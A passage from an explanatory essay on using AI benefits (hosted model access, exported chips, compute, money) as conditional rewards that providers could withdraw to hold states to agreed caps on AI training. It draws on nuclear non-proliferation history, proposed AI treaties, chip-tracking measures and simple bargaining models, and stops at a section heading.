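# Conditional AI benefits: using the threat of withdrawal to keep states to an agreement on AI restraint

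## What is a conditional AI benefit, and what bargains have been proposed?

A conditional AI benefit is something of value that comes from artificial intelligence (access to an advanced model, computing power, money) and that one state supplies to another for as long as the recipient keeps a promise to limit its own AI development. Suppose a mid-sized country could train a model close to the best in the world but agrees not to. It caps the computation that any laboratory on its territory may use in a training run, the process by which a model learns from data, and lets foreign inspectors into its data centres to check. In exchange, its hospitals, ministries and firms may use a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) that runs on servers abroad. If inspectors later find undeclared chips being used for a training run far above the cap, the supplier cuts off access to the model.

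No agreement of this kind is publicly known to be in force. Since 2024, researchers have outlined several possible bargains, drawing heavily on nuclear diplomacy, where governments have offered technology alongside demands for restraint since the 1950s.

### The terms

The *provider* is the supplier of the model. It may be a state, a group of states or a company, or two of these together, with a firm running the servers and its government signing the agreement. The *recipient* is the country that accepts the cap. In return for the model, it offers *restraint*, a verifiable promise not to develop AI systems beyond an agreed limit. The provider needs verification to know when to stop supplying the model.

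The hidden training run is a *breakout*, an attempt to exceed the agreed limit. A breakout can also be open, as when a government expels the inspectors and announces a national programme. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the word only for an attempt to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) before anyone else can stop it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race towards such systems.

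*Conditionality* is the rule that ties the start or continuation of a benefit to stated conduct. A *suspension* is a temporary, reversible withdrawal of all or part of the benefit, for example of coding tools but not medical ones. A *revocation* ends the benefit with no set path to restoring it.

A provider may offer a benefit for one of three purposes. The first is to persuade a country to sign, and a lump sum on signature would do that. The second is to keep a country complying after it has signed. A lump sum would not work here, because the provider cannot withhold money that the recipient has already spent. The benefit has to be ongoing, and the recipient has to believe that it will continue if the recipient complies and stop if it breaks out of the agreement. The third is to bring back a country that has cheated, by offering to restore what it lost. Continued compliance is the central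 problem, since a state can sign, collect the benefit and then cheat, but most of the AI proposals discuss benefits as a reason to join.

### The nuclear model

The usual template is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties by Scher and colleagues' count. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In Article IV, the parties affirm an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and agree to exchange equipment, materials and information for those purposes as fully as possible.

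Scholars disagree about whether the treaty's drafters meant this as a trade. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager treat it as one. In their formal model, a technological leader shares its knowledge so that a laggard gives up racing. Dane Swango, who has studied how the United States approached the negotiation, disputes that reading.

The disagreement affects how states see a cut-off of peaceful technology. If the technology was given in exchange for the promise not to acquire weapons, the provider may stop supplying it when the recipient breaks that promise. If Article IV recognizes a right that states already had, the same cut-off looks like confiscation of that right, and recipients have reason to resent it and prepare for it. The wording supports both views, because it calls the right inalienable but requires parties to exercise it in conformity with their promise. The treaty has no clause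 on ending help to a violator. The IAEA's own statute provides that power, and the agency has occasionally cut its technical aid.

If the nuclear model were applied to AI, a supply cut-off would be easier to organise, but the threat of one might have to deter every state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, so fewer suppliers would have to agree to a cut-off. The nuclear regime has continued even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues, however, regard a single superintelligence, built anywhere, as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that premise,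 a threat that deters nine states out of ten has failed. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or slower to arrive, could accept a record like the NPT's.

### What the AI proposals offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal that draws most plainly on nuclear history. Its title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's address to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about promoting its peaceful uses and containing its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI similarly, by regulating frontier AI at home, working to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and sharing benefits that compensate other states for the burden of regulating. The compensation is first of all a reason to join. But states would bear that burden every year, so the compensation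 would presumably have to continue too, and the provider could then stop it.

Belfield's scheme has three layers. First, each state regulates its own frontier developers and may bar companies that break the rules from amassing large numbers of advanced chips. Second, an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, monitors the national regimes against common safeguards and promotes research and benefit-sharing. Third, under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states that comply with the agency's safeguards may import state-of-the-art chips. Access to chips is therefore conditional for both companies and states. The offer is in effect addressed to every state that cannot make such chips itself. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of hardware. He concedes that the case for it would be far weaker if algorithms became much more efficient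 or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Scher and colleagues also offer chips as the benefit, but ask for much more in return. Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any set of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They set the limit at sixteen because someone training in secret on that many chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

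A state that accepts all this may own and run AI chips. It may also buy more from other parties with a presumption of approval, while sales to states outside the agreement are presumed denied. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and possess chips without a hostile response as a positive incentive to join. They add that parties could, if necessary, also deny outsiders cloud computing and access to models. Members may use another party's model only if its owner agrees.

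The United States and China would lead the coalition that provides the benefit, but they would also cap their own training. No higher authority could withhold American chips from the United States, so the threat of losing supply applies to states that buy their chips abroad. China is somewhere in between because it has what Scher and colleagues call an emerging domestic supply chain.

Other researchers start from the question of who gains from AI, and address restraint later or only in part. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power and training for engineers; access to finished systems, perhaps at lower prices in poorer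 countries; or the financial proceeds. Some advocates of sharing want faster growth in developing countries, others want those countries to build their own AI industries, and some analysts in leading states see sharing as a geopolitical tool. Conditional benefits fit this last motive, because making access depend on adopting common rules could draw states into international safety standards.

Two of the difficulties that Clare and colleagues list are central to any such bargain. The first is that the benefit may be redundant. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models over the internet is falling fast. A recipient that can get nearly the same thing elsewhere has little to lose from a cut-off. The second is that some arrangements would leave the recipient reliant on a frontier state, which could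 then use that reliance to influence it. Clare and colleagues note that a provider with geopolitical aims may count this as an advantage. The two sides' interests seem bound to conflict here, because the provider's hold comes from the reliance that a cautious recipient would try to avoid.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, focuses on countries of the "Global Majority", roughly those outside the rich West. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", which is a broader aim than holding a state to a cap on AI training. A provider that cut off a poor country's access over a breach would be acting against the goal of redistribution to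 serve the goal of non-proliferation. Any attempt to use development aid as leverage faces the same tension.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Despite the similar name, its recommended provisions put conditions on AI development and offer states no benefit for taking part. Above a threshold of training computation, a developer could continue only if auditors were satisfied with the model and with the firm's security and management. If government safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that work on the model paused.

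Some of the earlier work that Scholefield and colleagues survey does involve incentives. Robert Trager and others propose an international body that would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The benefit is market access, which a state would presumably lose along with its certificate. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and others that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms. That is mildly encouraging for a bargain with material stakes, although a trade treaty differs from a security treaty with trade benefits attached.

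### What happens to a state that cheats or leaves

"Withdrawal" can mean that a provider takes back a benefit or that a state quits a treaty. Scher and colleagues provide for both.

Under their draft, any party may raise a concern about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, may order an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. The order to give up hardware amounts to a revocation, since the article on penalties has no procedure for returning the chips. The monitoring rules include something closer to a suspension. If inspectors cannot be sure enough what a set of chips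 is doing, the operator must power it off, and nobody has to prove a breach first.

Council decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the same possible penalties, but its council has fifteen members and decides such matters by majority.

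In either version, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must place its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. They are thinking of North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, and they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then leave. For the same reason, they would let members sell chips to one another fairly freely but require consensus on the council for sales of chip-making equipment.

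A government determined to leave seems unlikely to spend its last year as a member dismantling its own data centres. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards: kill switches through which the United States and China could each shut down the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several states renew a licence, and data centres in third countries that could seize them. They leave these out of the draft agreement, but it does let parties use force against members and non-members, including a state that has left by the proper procedure. A government considering a breakout would have to consider the risk of air strikes as well as the loss of chips. We could therefore learn little from even perfect compliance about how well the threat of losing benefits deters states.

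The other proposals have less detailed terms for withdrawing benefits. Under Belfield's import rule, a state that stops complying with the safeguards may no longer import chips, but an import ban on its own doesn't affect chips that have already arrived. Clare and colleagues set out no procedure for withdrawing a benefit in their summary. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has no cut-off clause because it offers no benefit.

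### Where diplomacy stands

In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop, and that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. The two governments have since agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

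Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical path to their agreement in six stages. The second stage includes secure channels between officials, and the third includes negotiations over training caps and chip monitoring. Neither the channels nor the negotiations limit anyone's training runs, so at this point a provider has no promise of restraint to tie a benefit to.

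## Which AI benefits can a provider take back?

A threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the provider can withdraw it and the recipient would be worse off without it. AI benefits differ widely on both counts. A company can block a country from its servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a model that the country has already downloaded. We can compare benefits by how fast the provider can stop them, what the recipient keeps, how quickly that loses value, and what could replace them.

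Whether a provider can take back a benefit depends largely on whether it is a *flow*, which stops when the provider stops supplying it, or a *stock*, which stays with the recipient. Electricity from a neighbouring country's grid is a flow, while a generator is a stock. Access to a hosted model and rented computing power are flows. Chips, downloaded models and technical skills are stocks. Money is a flow until the provider pays it, when it becomes a stock. The distinction can blur, because a flow usually leaves something behind and a stock often needs a flow to stay useful.

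### Benefits that stop when supply stops

A hosted model runs on servers that the provider's company controls, and the recipient's ministries and firms send requests to it over the internet. The company can start refusing those requests almost at once, for one account or for a whole country. Some people would get round a national block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, but a health ministry could hardly run its systems that way. (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in a GovAI report that these networks could also undermine lower prices for poor countries.)

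The recipient keeps whatever it has already made with the model's help, such as working software or a translated archive. It may also have saved enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, which is called distillation. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on research by the analyst firm RedMonk. Developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than as copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model at all. The obvious penalty is to close the account, which would not worry a government that expects to lose it anyway.

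Rented computing power is nearly as easy to stop. According to Dennis and colleagues, one advantage of cloud computing is that a supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. But a recipient can use rented chips to train its own model, and if it copies the model to its own machines before the cut-off, it can keep using it afterwards.

A state that loses access to one provider's chips may also rent chips from another. American rules barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but for several years these companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there met this demand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, responded with a rule that took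 effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule also restricts how data centres use chips after export. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the rule's legal basis looks open to challenge. To deny a state rented computing power, a provider therefore needs some leverage over every large company that rents it out, including foreign ones.

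### Benefits that stay with the recipient

Exported chips are the main benefit in the schemes of Belfield and of Scher and colleagues. A provider can stop new shipments within weeks (the November rule gave goods already on their way 30 days to arrive), but the chips already delivered keep running. They work as fast as before and lose value only relative to newer chips, probably over years. Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train. A recipient with enough chips could therefore finish a forbidden training run before the lack of new ones slowed it down. Each delivery also gives the recipient more hardware that it could use to attempt a breakout, a drawback that hosted access mostly avoids.

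A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot delete or disable that copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The same permanence protects a recipient from being cut off. A licence could forbid use after a breach, but it is unlikely to stop a state that has already broken a security treaty.

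However, running the largest open models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, occupies about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its configuration for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Another set-up needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. A recipient bound by the sixteen-H100 limit that Scher and colleagues propose could probably run such a model only on machines that inspectors could find.

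Training courses and technical know-how are stocks too, but Dennis and colleagues observe that knowledge of training methods has limited effect without computing power and good data. A provider can therefore make a stock less useful by stopping the flow that goes with it. Skilled people may also emigrate. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Those who stay add to a country's *latent capability*, the skills, hardware and industry that would let it start a forbidden programme quickly, and a provider cannot take that capability away by cutting off benefits.

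Financial benefits can be cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund. The provider can cancel next year's transfer, but it would have to seize shares to take them back. The recipient can spend money it has already received on anything, including another supplier's chips, and money from a different donor is just as useful as the provider's.

| Benefit | How fast the provider can stop it | What the recipient keeps | How quickly the remainder loses value | What could replace it |
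|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access (flow) | Minutes to hours | Past outputs, perhaps an imitation model | Slowly for outputs; within months for an imitation | An open model or another company's model |
| Rented computing power (flow) | Hours to days | Results and trained models already copied out | Within months for a trained model | Another cloud company, or chips of its own |
| Exported chips (stock) | Weeks for new shipments; delivered chips keep running | Every delivered chip | Probably over years | Rented, smuggled or home-made chips |
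| Downloaded weights (stock) | Never, except for future releases | The whole model | It works as before but falls behind within months | Newer open models |
| Training and know-how (stock) | At once for future courses | Everything learned | Slowly, unless skilled people leave or lack chips | Published research, other countries' universities |
| Money (flow, then stock) | At the next payment | Everything already paid | Hardly, apart from inflation | Other donors and lenders |

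The timings are rough judgements. Even so, an agreement that relies on the threat of a cut-off should favour hosted models and rented computing power, but the most detailed AI proposals rely on chips.

### Making exported chips revocable

Chips would suit such a bargain better if the provider could switch them off after delivery. Scher and colleagues mention one way to do this, a renewable licence, but leave it out of their draft. Each chip would contain a secure component that lets the chip run for a fixed period and then requires a new permission, signed with a cryptographic key that only the licensor holds. To cut a country off, the licensor would stop issuing permissions.

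If the licence lasted a month, a state could have up to a month of computing left after the provider decided to stop renewing it, possibly enough to finish a training run already under way. A daily licence would cut that to a day at most, but a lost connection could then shut down a data centre even if the state had kept to the agreement. The scheme also fails if the recipient's engineers, who would have physical access to the chips for years, find a way to bypass the component.

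In late 2026 this is still only a design. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites proposals for mutual kill switches, another safeguard that Scher and colleagues mention. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes that the parties will not have it. On that assumption, Finke argues, great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Belfield would introduce hardware controls in stages, starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, then adding records of who holds each chip and random audits, and finally features built into the chip.

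Location checks are much closer to general use. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a version in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. CSET concluded in September 2026 that such a system, backed by physical inspections, would cost a feasible but non-trivial amount. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also warns of significant shortcomings that have had too little attention.

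Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which dates from 2025, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud firms to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

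The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a general legal requirement for exported AI chips, was still a proposal in mid-November. It had passed a House committee, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes a companion version in the Senate's defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

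A location check shows where a chip is, but it does not show what the chip is computing or turn it off. A recipient that broke out inside its own declared data centre would pass every check. The checks would be more useful for detecting that a recipient had moved chips to a hidden site, or for stopping a state from restocking through smugglers after a cut-off.

AI chips need software updates from their manufacturer, and parts fail, so a provider has some power over the recipient without any new hardware. If it withheld security fixes and replacement parts, the recipient's computing capacity would decline, but slowly and unpredictably. The recipient could also stockpile spares beforehand or strip some machines to repair others.

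### Why the outside option limits leverage

A country that is cut off from an AI service loses the difference in value between that service and its best alternative, called its *outside option*, plus the cost of switching. Suppose a hosted model is worth *V* a year to the country, the best alternative is worth *A* a year, and switching has a one-time cost of *C*. The country then loses *T*(*V* − *A*) + *C* from a cut-off lasting *T* years. If *V* is 100, *A* is 90 and *C* is 15, it loses 45 over three years, although the hosted model would have been worth 300 over that time. Making the hosted model more generous strengthens the provider's threat only if the alternative improves by less.

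The main alternative to a hosted model is an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In the latest general measurement, the best open model was about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the leading open model's score on a common index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model overall, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate.

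Open models seem to lag further behind in some specialised work. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, open models trailed by four months on narrow tasks and about seven on simulated network attacks, although AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

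On these figures, a state that loses access to the best closed models could, in principle, soon be using something as good as the closed models of three to seven months earlier. This seriously limits leverage, since few governments would give up a major security aim to avoid falling back half a year. But how much the state would lose depends on what it uses the models for. An office that summarises documents may not notice the change, but a team defending a power grid against attackers with the newest models might. According to @IT, RedMonk thinks the important question is whether a model is good enough for practical work, a level that open models seem to have reached between April and July 2026.

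The lag between closed and open models also doesn't show whether a state could run the replacement. Mozilla also estimated a gap of about four months, but Tom's Hardware notes that this compares models that companies host for their customers. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below, both larger gaps than the four-month lag suggests. A state that reaches open models through a foreign cloud company still depends on that company. Switching also requires moving systems over, securing them and finding people to maintain them. In Mozilla's July survey, 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent open models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* attributes the difference mainly to the effort of deploying and managing a model.

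The outside option could also shrink. Raschka's gap for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out and had grown to 93 a month later, because closed models improved while Kimi stayed the same. If developers stopped publishing weights, the gap would keep widening. Meta has already moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has tightened its licence terms. The strongest open models are Chinese, so if China is among the providers, they could together restrict new releases. If it is not, an American threat to cut off hosted models would be weak against any state that is willing to use Chinese models and has enough chips to run them.

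### What a cut-off costs the provider

When a provider cuts off a recipient, its firms also lose a customer. After the November rule, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The rating agency S&P warned that it might downgrade the company, probably by one notch, citing stricter export controls, smuggling allegations and doubts about who would succeed its chief executive. The rule does not punish a broken promise of restraint, but a cut-off that did would presumably hurt the same firms, and they would lobby against it.

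Customers who believed they had done nothing wrong were also affected. BIS maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, an interpretation that will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review. Chip designers in Israel, an American partner, face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status, according to Holland & Knight. Other buyers may conclude that a dispute they have no part in could cut off their own supply.

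Withdrawing hosted models would probably harm civilians most, because the cut-off is so fast. A hospital that relies on one to check prescriptions would lose it at the same moment as the government that broke the agreement, perhaps before staff had an alternative ready. If the provider stopped supplying chips instead, both the hospital and the government would have months to prepare.

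## When is the threat of losing a benefit enough to prevent breakout?

A government that has accepted a cap on AI training can comply and keep receiving the benefit each year, or it can try to break out and risk losing it. The threat of a cut-off deters the attempt if the government expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. The condition below is a simplified illustration with invented numbers and is not taken from the literature. The published models concern nuclear weapons and include bargaining, which this condition leaves out.

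### A condition for compliance

Suppose the recipient gets a benefit worth *b* each year while it complies. After a cut-off it gets only *s* a year, from its best alternative. It values a benefit next year at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today. If it starts to cheat, the provider finds out and cuts it off permanently *D* years later. The attempt costs *c*. With probability *q* it succeeds after *T* years and brings a gain worth *W*, which the state keeps in spite of the cut-off. The recipient complies if

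*d*<sup>*D*</sup>(*b* − *s*)/(1 − *d*) + *c* ≥ *q* · *d*<sup>*T*</sup> · *W*

The left side is the state's losses from cheating in every future year, discounted to today, plus the cost of the attempt. The right side is the gain from a successful breakout, discounted for the wait and multiplied by the probability of success.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *D* is one year, *T* is three years, and *b* − *s* and *c* are both 10. A loss of 10 a year forever, starting now, has a present value of 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. Because the loss starts a year later, its present value is 90, and adding *c* for the attempt itself brings the total to 100. If the chance of success is 0.3, the right side is 0.3 × 0.729 × *W*. The threat therefore deters breakout as long as *W* is no more than about 457, or about 46 times the state's yearly loss. If the chance of success is 0.8, the limit falls to about 171.

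The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were, with a 0.3 chance of success unless stated.

| Change | Largest *W* that the threat deters |
|---|---|
| None | 457 |
| The chance of success is 0.8 | 171 |
| The cut-off comes after three years instead of one | 379 |
| The benefit is worth only 5 a year more than the alternative | 251 |
| There is an even chance that the provider never finds out | 251 |
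| The cut-off lasts only three years | 157 |
| The attempt costs 30 | 549 |
| Success takes five years instead of three | 565 |
| The state values next year's benefit at 0.8 of this year's | 326 |

The limit depends on the benefit only through *b* − *s*, the benefit's advantage over the outside option. Halving that advantage lowers the limit from 457 to 251.

Nuclear history provides some evidence that the threat of losing a benefit can be enough. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that states which depended heavily on the United States for their economy or security didn't start weapons programmes because they had the most to lose from American sanctions. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons and faced sanctions. Sanctions were least likely to move these regimes, which is why they seem to fail so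 often. The same bias would affect the record of an AI agreement, since the states a provider had to cut off would mostly be those with little to lose.

The value of *b* is also based on what the recipient expects to receive, not on what the agreement promises. If the recipient thinks the provider will stop supplying the benefit anyway, it has nothing to lose by cheating. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) similarly argues that sanctions give a state little reason to change its conduct if almost nothing it does will lift them, however much harm they do.

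A two-year delay in detection weakens the threat less than we might expect, lowering the limit from 457 to 379. An even chance of never being found out lowers it to 251. Withdrawing the benefit only briefly lowers the limit even further, because most of the loss lies in later years. A provider known to forgive quickly or overlook breaches therefore gives up much of its leverage. The formula understates the value of early detection, however, because it assumes that the provider only withdraws the benefit. A provider that discovers the attempt in its first year has two more years to stop it by other means.

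Cutting off the benefit could also make breakout less likely to succeed, if the programme needs what the provider supplies. For example, a state that secretly used rented computing power for a forbidden training run would lose both the benefit and its means of breaking out. But such a benefit also helps the programme until the provider discovers what the state is doing.

Hardware controls affect *q*, *c* and *T*. The limit of sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues propose would make a secret training run slower and more likely to fail. Such controls can do more to deter breakout than a generous benefit. If weak controls let the chance of success rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the provider would have to increase *b* − *s* from 10 to about 28.5 to keep deterring a state with a *W* of 457.

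The provider can do little about *d*. A government that expects to lose power next year, or fears an invasion, may care little about benefits ten years away. The provider can't easily change *W* either. If a state expected AI to put it beyond the reach of all its rivals, no plausible benefit would outweigh that gain.

### Why a state might accept payment instead of building

In the formula, the size of the benefit is fixed. In a negotiation, though, the provider decides what to offer, and the recipient can threaten to build if the offer is too small. We need to know whether either side would keep the resulting bargain.

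In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), William Spaniel recounts how his model showed that offering a state concessions in return for ending its nuclear programme can work. He had set out to prove the opposite in 2009, after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept such a deal. He thought it must fail because a strong state would have no reason to keep making concessions to a weak one.

In another invented example, two states divide something worth 100 a year, perhaps territory or trade. The weaker state currently gets 30. With nuclear weapons it could insist on 60, but building and maintaining them would cost 10 a year, leaving it with 50. If the stronger state offers it 50 a year not to build them, the weaker state is as well off as it would be with the weapons, and the stronger state keeps 50 instead of the 40 it would have against an armed rival.

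Neither side gains by breaking this deal. If the stronger state stops paying, the weaker one builds, and the stronger state's share falls to 40. If the weaker state takes the money and then builds, it ends up with the 50 it already had. The deal is possible because it saves the 10 a year that would otherwise be spent on weapons. Spaniel's chapter setting out the model, *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, describes this saving as a surplus that the two states can split, and that disappears if the concessions stop.

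The stronger state doesn't always have to make concessions. If weapons cost the weaker state 40 a year, building them would leave it with only 20, less than the 30 it gets without them, so it doesn't build. The weaker state also doesn't build if it expects the stronger state to start a preventive war in response. The stronger state would do so if war would leave it with 55 a year, more than the 40 it would get by letting its rival arm. Concessions are needed only when building would leave the weaker state better off and the threat of war isn't believable.

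Very cheap weapons cause a different problem. If they cost 1 a year, the weaker state demands 59 and the stronger one saves almost nothing by paying. The stronger state then loses interest in concessions and may have a reason to attack, according to the political scientist Phil Arena's explanation of an early version of the model in Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012). The weaker state does best when weapons are cheap enough to make its threat believable but expensive enough that it would rather not carry it out. Spaniel (2016), in a talk also called *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, concludes that a state sometimes benefits from making its own nuclear option more expensive.

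A recipient of AI benefits could give up some of its ability to break out by letting inspectors register its chips and by keeping its larger clusters at declared sites. It might get a better offer as a result.

Arena notes that Spaniel's basic model leaves out secret building, so the stronger state always learns at once that the other has started. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a state that hid a training run could collect the benefit while it prepared to break out. Spaniel takes up imperfect monitoring later in the book.

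AI restraint may also fail to save a recipient money. Nuclear weapons are mostly an expense, but a large data centre can earn income, so a government might expect a national AI programme to pay for itself even if it never passed the cap. There would then be no saving to share, and the provider would have to bear the whole cost of persuading the recipient.

### When bargains of this kind fail

Even if concessions can work this well, some states still build nuclear weapons. One of Spaniel's explanations is that a state may build them because it expects to lose the ability to do so later. Its rival would like to promise concessions forever, but would have no reason to keep making them once the state could no longer build weapons.

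Suppose the weaker state in the example can build weapons only this year. The stronger state could offer it all 100 this year, but from next year the weaker state could no longer threaten to build, so it would go back to getting 30 a year. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the offer is worth 100 + 270, or 370. Building weapons gives the weaker state 50 a year for ever, which is worth 500. Even the largest possible offer this year is too small to make up for the lower benefits in later years.

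*Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) uses a variant of this argument to explain the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949. In Spaniel's account, the United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to credibly threaten a preventive war. Moscow worried that the threat would become credible later, so it used this "window of opportunity" to build a bomb before then.

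A country could be in a similar position with AI if export controls were about to tighten, or if the leading states seemed likely to become able to disable its data centres. It would have to act before it lost the chance. A strict agreement might even encourage breakout, since a recipient that had handed over its chips would have nothing left to threaten the provider with if the benefits stopped. This is a reason to leave recipients with some latent capability, although that also makes breakout easier.

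Spaniel's other explanation is that the stronger state may not know how easily the weaker state could build weapons, or what it has already done in secret. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that weapons would cost the weaker state 20 a year, so that an offer of 40 is enough to stop it building, and a 30 per cent chance that they would cost 10, so that it needs 50. If the stronger state offers 50, the weaker state won't build, and the stronger state keeps 50. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the offer works and gets 40 when the weaker state builds, for an average of 54. The stronger state therefore does better on average by offering 40 and accepting a 30 per cent risk of proliferation.

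An AI provider would face a similar choice, probably with less information. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and reactors, but a recipient's AI progress might consist largely of better algorithms that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. If the provider believed that even one breakout would be catastrophic, it should value the failure at far less than 40 and pay the higher price.

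### Why the stage of the programme matters

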